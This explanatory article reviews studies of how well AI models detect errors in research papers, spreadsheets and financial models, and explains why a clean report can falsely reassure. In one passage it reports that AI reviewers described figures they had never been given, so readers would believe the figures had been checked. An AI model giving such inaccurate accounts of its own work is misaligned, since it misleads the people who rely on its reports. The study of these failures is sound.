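# Using AI systems to check published calculations: what error-detection studies show about false reassurance

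## What a checker's verdict is worth

An AI checker is a language model, or a system built around one, used to find errors in a finished document or judge whether it is correct. The document may be a research paper, a spreadsheet or a company's accounts. A checker sometimes objects to sound work, and someone loses time looking into the objection. It also sometimes passes faulty work, which nobody notices at the time because a report of "no serious problems" reads the same whether the document is sound or the checker missed a mistake. How much such a report should raise anyone's confidence depends mostly on how often the checker finds errors that are there. Researchers have measured this in several ways, including inserting errors on purpose and auditing published papers.

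### The black plastic case

In 2024 Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder published a study in *Chemosphere* of flame retardants in black plastic household products. They wanted to know whether plastic from old electronics was ending up in items such as kitchen utensils and toys. They estimated that a person using contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one retardant, BDE-209, and compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to carry any health risk. The reference dose is 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 ng a day for a 60 kg adult, but they wrote 42,000. The estimated intake therefore seemed to be 83% of the reference dose, when it was actually 8%.

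Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, pointed out the error in the office's article *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* In December 2024, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder confirmed both figures in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* and withdrew the statement that intake would approach the reference dose. Liu told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the error did not affect the study's findings or recommendations. That is fair for the finding that the products contained flame retardants, but the comparison with the reference dose mattered most to a reader deciding whether to throw out a spatula.

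The intake estimate on the other side of the comparison was also wrong. In July 2025, in a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reported that they had misinterpreted the formula behind it. They cut the estimate from 34,700 to 7,900 ng a day, which is under 2% of the reference dose. The first correction had repeated the 34,700 figure. Toxic-Free Future (2025), the organisation where Liu and Schreder work, again said that the core findings stood because the exposure estimate was only an example in the discussion.

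The multiplication error caught the attention of people interested in AI, and one user pasted the paper's text into o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, with a one-line request to check the math. o1 found the error at once, but other models missed it. Steve Newman then started the Black Spatula Project, an open volunteer effort to learn how many errors language models can find in scientific papers, how serious those errors are, and which models and prompts work best. Heise's *No more calculation errors?* reports that the volunteers had analysed around 500 papers early on, at 15 cents to several dollars each. A second project, the startup YesNoError, had run more than 37,000 papers in two months, though people still had to check most of what it reported. Newman said his project's biggest bottleneck was the shortage of experts to do that checking.

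*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) credits the Black Spatula Project as its inspiration and proposes that models check manuscripts for critical errors and leave judgements of novelty and significance to human reviewers.

Early tallies from such projects are hard to interpret. ChainStories' *How I built a multi million dollar startup in 24 hours* (2025), a promotional interview with YesNoError's founder, reports more than 100 errors in over 10,000 papers. These figures don't show how many errors the system missed in the papers it passed, or how many of the reported errors were real.

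### Four faults in a calculation

A calculation can contain errors in its arithmetic, copied values, formula, units, or premise. A checker that has only the document can detect some of these much more easily than others.

Wrong arithmetic means that the stated inputs do not give the stated result, as when 60 times 7,000 is given as anything other than 420,000. If the document prints the inputs, a checker can find the error by recomputing the result from them, preferably in code and without first seeing the stated value. A checker can't do this if the document prints only the result, such as a mean over unpublished data.

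A wrongly copied value leaves the arithmetic intact, so recomputing the sheet only reproduces the wrong total. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) reports an example from a model that was building spreadsheets instead of checking them. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude five problems for which they already had trusted solutions. They judged its spreadsheet models correct, even though Claude had changed a data value. A checker can detect this kind of error from the document alone if the same quantity appears twice with different values, or if the value is obviously absurd. Otherwise someone has to compare the input with the table, dataset or paper it came from (source tracing).

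A checker can often spot a unit error on the page, for instance when the two sides of an equation have different dimensions, but the misuse of a formula borrowed from another paper is harder to spot. Liu and her co-authors took their formula from Kuang and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Brominated flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils*. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* explains that they applied it to the median levels in the products they tested. The corrected calculation is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, or about 7,900, where 250,000 is the median concentration in ng per gram and 0.117 is the fraction of the retardant that passes into cooking oil. A checker had to open the 2018 paper to see that the original figure misapplied the formula, since redoing the multiplication by 60 would not have shown this.

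When a calculation rests on a wrong premise, every step can be right and the result still won't describe what the author says it does. The transfer rate in the black plastic estimate came from experiments that kept pieces of plastic in hot oil. Schwarcz, who gives the conditions as 15 minutes at 160 °C, thought this a poor imitation of a spatula in a frying pan. In their second correction, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments might overstate or understate real leaching. They also noted that the four samples behind the new figure were utensil grips, which may never touch the oil. A checker can often find such a premise in the document, but judging it takes knowledge of the subject, and experts may disagree.

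However, a model may retain enough of a cited paper from training to detect a misquotation without opening it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 recent preprints and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. Models working without the cited papers caught far more of the false citations in machine learning than in astrophysics, probably because they had retained more of the machine-learning literature. So which errors are visible from the document alone depends somewhat on the field, and a user has little way of knowing what a given model has retained.

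### The measures, and three meanings of "false positive"

To score a checker, researchers need documents whose errors they already know. They can insert the errors themselves (planted errors) or collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake. Each objection the checker raises is called a flag. The main measures differ in their denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
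| Detection rate, or recall | known errors that the checker finds | all known errors |
| Precision | flags that point to real errors | all flags |
| False-flag share | flags that are wrong | all flags |
| False-alarm rate | sound documents that the checker calls faulty | all sound documents |
| Rate of wrongful approval | verdicts of "correct" on wrong work | all pieces of wrong work |

Precision, the share of a checker's findings that are correct, is easy to confuse with detection, the share of existing errors it finds. Only detection bears directly on missed errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 over published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 findings they examined, a precision of 83.2%. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, which quotes the figure, warns that precision in a sample is not the prevalence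 of errors across the literature. Precision doesn't measure detection either, since a checker that raised one correct flag in a thousand papers, and no others, would have a precision of 100% even if it missed many errors.

The phrase "false positive" is more confusing, because papers use it in three different senses. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the false-flag share. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* uses it in the false-alarm sense. It reports that 21 chatbots, asked which papers on a list had been retracted, wrongly named almost 18% of one author's intact papers. In studies where a model judges whether a solution is right, "correct" can be the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the model approved. Other studies call the same event a false negative. A low false-positive rate therefore indicates few missed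 errors only when the phrase is used in this third sense.

The first two senses can give different numbers for the same reviews. Skepthical, a multi-agent reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, raised 106 flags on 15 "clean" astrophysics papers, meaning papers in which nobody had planted errors. The judging panel found three of the flags (2.8%) clearly false. Those three could be in one, two or three papers, so between 7% and 20% of the papers drew a clearly false objection. The papers are also not known to be sound, since the panel either confirmed the other 103 flags as real issues or found them ambiguous.

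The false-flag share can also rise when the number of false flags falls. When the same researchers gave GPT-5.5 longer instructions for the machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share rose from 9% to 13%.

Some false-alarm rates are reported without a denominator. Heise puts the Black Spatula Project's rate at around ten percent but doesn't say ten percent of what. If it means ten percent of flags, then 90% of flags are real. If it means ten percent of sound papers, the share of flags that are real can be much lower. Suppose 50 papers in 1,000 contain a serious error, and the checker catches 30 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 sound papers. Only 30 of the 125 flagged papers, or 24%, then contain a serious error.

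### The chance of an error after a pass

A pass, as the term is used here, is a report that names no serious error, whether or not it lists minor caveats. A serious error is one that would change a conclusion the reader means to rely on. The worth of a pass then follows from three quantities:

- p, the share of documents of this kind that contain a serious error
- d, the share of those faulty documents that the checker catches
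- f, the share of sound documents that it wrongly calls faulty (the false-alarm rate)

Take 1,000 documents with p = 30%, d = 60% and f = 5%. These inputs are illustrative and come from no particular study. Of the 300 faulty documents the checker catches 180 and passes 120. Of the 700 sound ones it wrongly flags 35 and passes 665. That makes 785 passes, 120 of them on faulty documents, so a document that has passed still has a 15% chance of containing a serious error. In general:

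chance of an error after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The next table keeps f at 5% and varies the other two, again with invented inputs.

| Share of faulty documents caught (d) | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 5% | 28% | 58% |
| 60% | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 4% | 14% |

With d at 12%, a pass should barely lower a reader's estimate of the chance of error, from 30% to 28%. False reassurance is the gap between that 28% and the reader's actual estimate after seeing a clean report. The left-hand column is also easy to misread, because a 5% chance of error after a pass from the weakest checker looks like a good result, but the chance was already 5% before the check.

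False alarms matter much less to this calculation. If f rises from 5% to 20% in the middle case, the chance of an error after a pass rises only from 15% to 18%. This is because a pass multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − d)/(1 − f), and the denominator stays close to one for any checker that rarely flags sound work. If d and f are equal, the factor is one and the verdict carries no information.

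A second opinion from a different model is worth having, but applying the factor twice overstates its value because the two checkers don't miss errors quite independently. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the errors different systems caught were partly correlated. Seven of the 100 got past every system.

### From errors to documents

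The formula requires the share of faulty documents that a checker catches. Experiments usually report the share of errors caught, and their documents usually contain several errors each. Zubeldia and colleagues put four in each copy, and Litvak put an average of ten in each paper.

Suppose a checker has a 60% chance of finding each error, independently of the others. In a copy with four errors, it will find at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴) but all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If a paper has a single serious error, the checker will find it 60% of the time. This last figure is the safest to use, since a reader who has just received a pass is usually worried about one bad number, but it assumes that a lone error is as easy to find as one of four. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the severity of the other errors in a copy made no measurable difference to detection, but they had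 no copies with just one error, so they could not test whether the presence of other errors matters.

The same arithmetic applies to someone who corrects everything a checker flags and then considers the paper clean. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 errors. If we again assume that each error is caught independently, a system with that rate has about a 3% chance of catching all ten errors in a paper.

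A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of error. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 80% of the planted numerical errors but only 47% of the false citations. If each kind of error has a prior chance (p) of 30% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5%, a pass from Skepthical would lower the chance of a numerical error to 8%, but the chance of a false citation only to 19%. Zubeldia and colleagues list false confidence caused by this uneven detection among the risks of using such tools at scale.

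The list of small criticisms that comes with many passes isn't good evidence of a thorough check. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the planted numerical errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 13%. Both were single-call reviews, in which the model receives the document and writes its report without tools. Access to tools doesn't guarantee a thorough check either. An agent is a model that works in several steps and can run code, open files or search. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave that one-sentence request to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it could have run Python, but it read each astrophysics PDF and replied without writing any scripts. An enforced check doesn't depend on the agent's choice, because the system always runs it.

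A checker could have questioned the choice of products in the black plastic paper, asked for a longer discussion of limitations and corrected a few typos without multiplying 60 by 7,000. To know whether it did the multiplication, a reader needs a record of the values it recomputed, with the inputs and results.

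## Errors planted in research papers

Most of the detection rates quoted so far come from one planted-error experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues. It is also the most informative one on research papers, because they graded the errors by severity and ran every checker on unaltered copies as well.

### How the experiments work

Researchers usually start from recent papers, because a model that saw the original in training could notice a planted error by remembering the correct text. Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026. Both dates fall after the training cutoff of every model they used. None of the preprints was longer than 20 pages.

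To create the errors, a language model read each paper's LaTeX source, the text file that produces the PDF, and proposed one change at a time. There were four types of change: numerical errors, mathematical errors, misreported citations, and general issues such as typos or contradictions between sections. Each type came in three severities: subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle edit changed the upper end of a ratio in one abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body of the paper kept the old value. A clear edit altered a paper that reported a 200-fold speed-up, which cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The edit changed 4 minutes to 6, which no longer fits the speed-up. A blatant edit changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in an abstract, although the paper's table still listed 14.

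Each paper had three altered copies and one unaltered copy. Each altered copy contained one error of each type, and across the three copies each type appeared once at each severity. This would have made 360 errors, but one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the three mathematical errors, leaving 357.

Someone then has to confirm that a checker could find the error, and the experiments differ a lot in how they do this. Zubeldia and colleagues used software that accepted an edit only if the passage it replaced occurred once, the citation labels were unchanged and the paper still compiled. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, kept the contradicting evidence in each manuscript and had the errors reviewed to confirm that a reader could detect them. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers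 from eight fields and used a second model to reject edits that looked like typos or did not make the paper wrong.

The checker then reviews the altered copy, and judges compare its report with the list of planted errors. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three models from different companies judged by majority vote. Another model call, this time with the full PDF, re-examined the uncertain cases (about 35%) and reversed 2.7% of all verdicts.

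The judges credit a review that identifies the planted error anywhere in its text, so a passing remark near the end can count as much as an opening objection. Some reviews counted as detections would therefore still read as approving the paper, and the chance that a checker warns of a serious problem may be lower than its detection rate.

### What a single request finds

The simplest checkers in the study each made a single call to a model, using the one-sentence request for a referee report, which did not mention calculations or errors. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each model found.

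| Model | Field | Numerical | Mathematical | Citations | General | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 80.0 | 73.8 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 55.8 | 32.5 | 9.3 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 13.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 80.0 | 77.8 | 28.9 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 55.6 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
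| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 4.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 |

The totals are uncertain by roughly six to nine percentage points in either direction, and many of the other figures by ten or more. The gaps between the models are much larger than these margins. With the earlier illustrative inputs (a 30% prior chance of a numerical error and a 5% false-alarm rate), a pass from GPT-5.5 on an astrophysics paper would lower the chance of such an error to 8%, compared with 17% for a pass from Claude Opus 4.7 and 28% for one from Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three were leading companies' models, and a user who knew only that "an AI checked it" could not tell which of these figures applied. More detailed prompts raised detection rates, especially for the weaker models, as a later section discusses.

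Nguyen and colleagues got a similar total for GPT-5.5. Given a single prompt to list every issue in a paper, it found 59.8% of the errors planted in 24 papers. Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%, noticeably more than in the other study, perhaps because the prompt was different. Four smaller, cheaper models found between 15% and 31%.

The two studies differ, though, on which errors are easy to find. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found numerical errors more often than any other type. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, it did worst on what they call surface errors (flipped signs, changed indices, altered numbers and wrong computations). It found 45.8% of these, compared with 67% each for false claims and flaws in experimental design.

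I think the difference comes from where the evidence of an error lies. Many of the numerical errors in the first study contradict another number elsewhere in the paper, while a surface error may change one symbol inside one equation.

Some of the planted errors may not be valid errors, which may also partly explain the results. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be valid. The doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims.

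A tool built for reviewing papers may be no better than a general model. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online service, found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, though it reads only the first 15 pages. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a planted-error benchmark and a detector based on a small model that anyone can download and run. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran that detector, it found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, the field it was trained on, so a pass from it would be almost no evidence that a paper is free of errors.

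### Subtle and blatant errors

Detection mostly rose with severity. Across the ten systems that found an appreciable number of errors in astrophysics, the average detection rate for numerical errors was 54% for subtle errors, 59% for clear ones and 72% for blatant ones. The rate for citation errors rose from 9% to 24%.

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's detection rate rose much more steeply as errors became more obvious. It caught 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning, and every blatant one in both fields. Each of these figures comes from at most 15 papers, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A checker that catches 90% of blatant errors on average would catch 15 out of 15 about one time in five.

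General issues did not follow the pattern. In machine learning, the systems found 71% of the subtle issues, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle issues included typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot. The clear ones included a methods section that disagreed with the results, and a mention of preliminary checks that the paper never reported. So a review that corrects spelling gives little reason to think the model compared one section with another.

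Severity in this study describes how wrong the text is, not how much depends on it. Few readers would care that 0.34 had become 0.35. But the subtle mathematical errors included a flipped sign on a smaller term and a changed coefficient, and either could alter a result computed from the formula. The multiplication error in the black plastic paper was a factor of ten, with both inputs printed beside it, and it resembles the blatant errors that GPT-5.5 always caught.

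The arithmetic in the previous section assumed that a checker finds or misses each error independently. The number of errors that the systems found within a paper varied about as much as it would if that were true. This supports the assumption for papers with four errors per copy, but it can't show what happens when a copy has only one.

### Flags on the unaltered copies

The unaltered copies show how often a checker objects without good reason. GPT-4.1 picked out the definite objections in each review, and the researchers tested each type differently. With the one-sentence prompt, the false-flag share in astrophysics was 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.7% for GPT-5.5. In machine learning the shares were 5.9%, 3.5% and 9.2%, respectively. Gemini had the lowest share in machine learning but found only 11% of the planted errors with the same prompt, so a low false-flag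 share is no reason to trust a checker when it reports no errors.

Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems combined, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. False flags about mathematics made up half of all false flags in both fields.

Zubeldia and colleagues don't explain this, and their method of judging the flags makes the cause hard to infer. Three models judged the general objections using the full PDF, and a Python script tested the numerical ones. The mathematics module of Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, judged the mathematical ones by turning statements into code and testing them with computer algebra and a units checker. Models may well misread derivations and object to correct equations, but the module may also reject some sound objections, such as those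 about a missing assumption, because they are difficult to express as testable equations. No person checked the verdicts on false flags. Readers should therefore expect to spend more time on mathematical flags than on others, but should not treat 67% as a measure of how often the models are wrong.

Even the general objections were hard to judge, because there was no answer key for objections to unaltered papers. The correlation between pairs of judges was 0.32 to 0.58 on whether such an objection identified a real problem, compared with 0.90 or higher on whether a review had found a planted error.

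### Older models and the picture in 2025

Alharbi found much lower detection rates. He planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, and collected 9,900 reviews of these and other submissions. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, older open-weight models that can read text and images. They detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. They detected 22.2% when the prompt included an instruction to compare numbers in the abstract with those in the results, and figures with their descriptions, which is the kind of check that would expose the errors.

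Results varied by type of error and by model. Pixtral caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. It caught 36% of the contradictions between numbers when it had only the text, and Qwen caught 1%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any trend reversals, such as text saying that accuracy "degrades with depth" when the tables show it improving. A reader could find this kind of error, which reverses a conclusion, by comparing one sentence with one table.

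Adding the figures made detection worse; the odds of catching an error were about 1.5 times as high with text alone. Nine of the errors were visible only in a figure, and the models did not reliably verify any visual error against its image. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received, so a reader of such a review would believe that someone had looked at them.

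The models' scores were just as uninformative. On a ten-point scale, their averages for different groups of papers ran from 7.0 to 8.1, while the human averages ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. Alharbi chose the groups partly by their human scores, which accounts for some of the human spread. Still, a model that gives about 7 both to papers that people rejected and to papers that they praised is not distinguishing between them. Adding the figures raised the scores but lowered detection. When Qwen acted as editor and read both reviews with the manuscript, its decisions agreed with the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6. Attaching prestigious or obscure affiliations to the papers changed neither the scores nor the detection of errors.

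The age of the models probably explains much of the 12.1% result. But in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far newer model, found about the same share of errors when it had only a one-sentence prompt. The two experiments used different errors, so the match may be a coincidence.

Two studies from 2025 also found weak detection. One of them, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), assembled 713 pairs, each with a paper and an error planted to invalidate one of its main claims. It asked five models to identify passages with errors and rank them by importance. GPT-5 did best, and its ten guesses included the planted error 39.1% of the time. Its first guess was right only 9.0% of the time, so someone who checked only that guess would have missed most of the errors it found.

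Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared automatic reviews of the same paper before and after an edit. They made 391 versions with faulty reasoning, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause, and 540 with harmless changes such as British spelling. The faulty reasoning had no significantly greater effect than the harmless changes on the reviews' scores, tone or attention to soundness. This held for every reviewer they tested, including ones based on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score produced clear differences on all three measures, so the method could have picked up an effect. Dycke and Gurevych didn't count how many reviews named the flaw, so the study gives no detection rate.

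### How the choice of errors affects the rates

A detection rate depends partly on which errors the researchers keep. Litvak discarded his first set because the models found the errors too easily, and built a harder one, partly by deleting sentences. Xi and colleagues had the model that planted each error search for it afterwards, and dropped the errors it found. After this and their other filters, 32% of the errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% of those from GPT-5 remained. The 39.1% rate is therefore for errors that one search had already missed. Zubeldia and colleagues applied no such filter, which could explain some of the difference between their results and those of 2025. Comparisons between checkers on the same set of errors are more reliable than any single rate.

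Repeating a check may catch errors that were missed the first time. GPT-5 later found 31% of the surviving errors it had planted, all of which it had missed during the filtering. Some of this is due to a looser matching rule and a different file format, but some may be chance variation between runs. When Litvak ran the same models three times, however, they found no additional errors.

Models planted the errors in almost all of these experiments, so the errors may be of a kind that models detect. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark. Models show little sign of being better at finding errors planted by their own family. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning errors and a Claude model planted the astrophysics errors. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1% of the machine-learning errors and 11.9% of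 the astrophysics errors. Models from different families may still plant and detect the same kinds of error. *SciReview* addresses this by having domain experts plant plausible conceptual errors in research texts written by experts, and it excludes mistakes that a simple lookup would expose.

Planted errors probably also differ from human ones in a more basic way. Planting an error usually changes only one passage, so the correct value often remains elsewhere in the paper and a checker can find the error by comparison. When an author makes a mistake in a spreadsheet or a script, the wrong value can carry through to the table, the abstract and the conclusion, which will then all agree. The misapplied formula in the black plastic study was an error of this kind, and no other figure in the paper contradicted the intake of 34,700 nanograms. The 80% that GPT-5.5 achieved on numerical errors is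 probably too optimistic for such errors, which a checker could find only by recomputing from the inputs or tracing the sources.

AI systems are also weak at detecting missing information. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were omissions. In one paper he had removed the details of the study's preregistration (a public plan filed before the data come in) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. A checker that tests only what is on the page would likewise pass a calculation with an unstated exclusion or an adjustment that the text no longer mentions.

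Some planted errors are not real errors, which lowers measured detection rates. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 planted errors and found 33 (82.5%) valid. If that share held for the whole set, and if GPT-5.5 got no credit for the invalid ones, its 59.8% detection rate would correspond to about 72% of the real errors. Human checks of *FLAWS* found a higher share of valid errors, at 90% for those generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% for those generated by GPT-5.

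Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Litvak drew his planted errors evenly from a list of categories, and Zubeldia and colleagues used equal numbers of four types. The average result on such a set would describe the literature only if real papers contained these kinds of error in the same proportions.

### Who decides what counts as a match

Models also do most of the grading, and this seems to be a smaller problem. One of the researchers on the main study graded every review of one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 reviews. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's grading and 31.1% by the researcher's. This check covers only one person's grading of one paper, but an error of a few percentage points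 would not change the order of the three models in the table above. A separate test of the panel's votes across all 30 papers found no tendency for the judges to favour reviews from their own companies' models.

*FLAWS* reported a larger check of its automatic grading. On 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, the grading wrongly credited six detections and missed one. But the check mainly tested whether a model had pointed to the right passage, which a model can do for the wrong reason.

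Alharbi's grading is more open to question because Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. It also did better than Qwen. Alharbi regraded 63 of Pixtral's judgements himself and agreed with 92.1% of them, at similar rates for both models' reviews. That makes a strong bias towards its own reviews unlikely, but Pixtral may still have proposed errors that it could find more easily than Qwen could.

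### Newer models

The most recent models tested in these full-paper experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though newer ones have since come out. Newer models did not always catch more errors. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, caught 56. But Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, fewer than the 59 caught by the older Opus 4.6, though this difference could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments (227 against 310), which gave it fewer opportunities to hit a planted error.

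In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested later models on a different task, picking the sounder of two experiment designs. They took 1,858 designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, such as test data leaking into training. The edit typically changed 2% of a text of about 1,050 words. A model got credit only if it chose correctly in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Fable 5 scored about 79%, with Opus 5 answering the items that Fable 5 declined.

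That is a large improvement over a few model generations, and the newest models would probably also beat the detection rates above. Models still sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice, and these mistakes are relevant to checking too. But the task is much easier than reviewing a paper in one respect. The model only has to pick the worse of two short texts, so it can't pass a faulty design by finding nothing wrong.

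## Errors planted in spreadsheets and financial statements

Papers usually print results without the working, but spreadsheets contain the formulas behind their figures, and financial statements show the items that make up each total. Errors planted in spreadsheets and financial statements are therefore a better test of whether a model can check a calculation. A model could catch many of the errors planted in papers just by noticing that two passages disagreed.

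### One error among 91,000 formulas

Ribes, Szende and colleagues at the consultancy Genesis Research planted 72 errors in a real cost-effectiveness model of a cancer treatment. They reported the results in *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, a conference abstract from November 2026. Such models estimate how many patients are stable, have got worse or have died at each point in time, and use those numbers to calculate costs and health benefits. This one had 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells.

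Each of 72 copies of the workbook contained one error, and a further copy contained all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every copy three times, with plain prompts and no extra tools. On the copies with one error, it found 56 to 60 of the 72 errors (78% to 83%) in each round of reviews. Across the three rounds, 58 errors were found at least twice and 64 at least once. The model caught nearly all the faulty calculation logic, structural faults and hardcoding (typed numbers where a formula belongs). It did worst on miscopied values and units.

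This design uses copies with just one error, which the main experiment on papers did not include. It is also more realistic because a spreadsheet recalculates, so a wrong value normally carries through to every total that depends on it, as it would if the author had made the mistake. But all 72 errors went into copies of one workbook, and the rate for another workbook could be quite different.

On the copy with all 72 errors, only 33 of them turned up in most rounds, and 51 turned up in at least one. A review may list only so many problems, however many there are, and errors in the same workbook may hide each other's effects. For either reason, detection rates from documents with many planted errors may understate the chance of finding a lone one. Different rounds also found different errors, which suggests that someone who has corrected a badly faulty workbook should run the check again.

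### What the missed errors had in common

Ribes and colleagues count 14 errors as undetected, meaning that no more than one round found them. In every case the altered cell was a valid formula that returned a believable number. They sort the 14 into four kinds, which these invented cells illustrate:

- Values that depend on a source. The cell for a drug's yearly cost contains `=2310*12`, but the price list gives 3,210 a month. Nothing in the workbook contradicts the lower price.
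- Label and unit errors that leave no sign. A row labelled "nursing cost per month" contains `=4*60`, for four hours at 60 an hour. The four hours are really for a three-week treatment cycle, but 240 would be a reasonable amount for either period.
- Isolated cells. One cell adds up the cost of end-of-life care with `=SUM(B4:B8)`, though the list runs to B9, so the total is 6,400 instead of 7,100. In a row of fifty similar sums the short range would stand out, but this cell has no neighbours like it.
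- Wrong references with plausible results. A formula that needs the share of patients still alive, 0.71, takes the share whose cancer hasn't progressed, 0.62, from the next column. Both are proportions that fall over time.

According to the abstract, only an external source could expose the missed errors. That is clearly true of the drug price, which someone has to compare with the price list, but it seems too strong for cells like the last two. A checker could find those errors from the workbook alone by using the headings and inputs to work out what each cell should contain.

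### Repeated runs miss the same errors

The published counts are enough to work out how often the rounds agreed. All three gave the same verdict on 59 errors, finding 51 and missing 8. Of the other 13 errors, 7 were found in two rounds and 6 in only one. The table compares these counts with those expected if each round had an independent 80% chance of finding each error.

| Rounds that found the error | Errors, actual | Errors, if rounds were independent |
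| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 51 | 36.9 |
| Two | 7 | 27.6 |
| One | 6 | 6.9 |
| None | 8 | 0.6 |

Together, the rounds found 64 of the 72 errors; independent rounds would have found about 71. When one round missed an error, another round also missed it 70% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the rounds were independent. Some errors were much harder to find than others, and repeating the check with the same model mostly finds the easy ones again.

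This makes three clean reports much less reassuring than they seem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a workbook contains a serious error, and a 5% chance that at least one of the three rounds raises a false alarm on a sound workbook. Three clean reports would then lower the chance of an error to about 5%, compared with 0.4% if the rounds were independent. A different model might miss fewer of the same errors, but without a price list it would be no better at telling a wrong price from a right one when both are believable.

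### A list of eight cells

Reviews in the cancer-model test flagged a median of 8 cells. Each copy contained only one planted error, so most of the cells flagged in a typical review were not the altered one. Some may have taken a wrong value from the altered cell. Others may have been flagged for real flaws in the original model, matters of style or mistaken objections. The abstract doesn't break them down, and it gives no result for an unaltered copy, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

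For about one copy in five, the list didn't include the planted error. A reader can still check the specific cells listed and perhaps correct a few. There is then a record that a review found problems and the author dealt with them. This seems like better evidence than a blank report, but the planted error remains. A list of eight cells also covers less than 0.01% of the workbook's formulas.

Tracelight (2026), a company that sells a spreadsheet-checking tool, planted 480 errors in 80 Excel workbooks, an average of six in each. The errors included broken links, flipped signs and sums that left out a row. Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% of them and GPT-5.5 found 31%. Opus listed more than 25 findings per workbook, most of them about style, missing documentation or constants typed into formulas. It found about two planted errors per workbook, so if each error matched one finding, fewer than one in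 ten findings identified a planted error.

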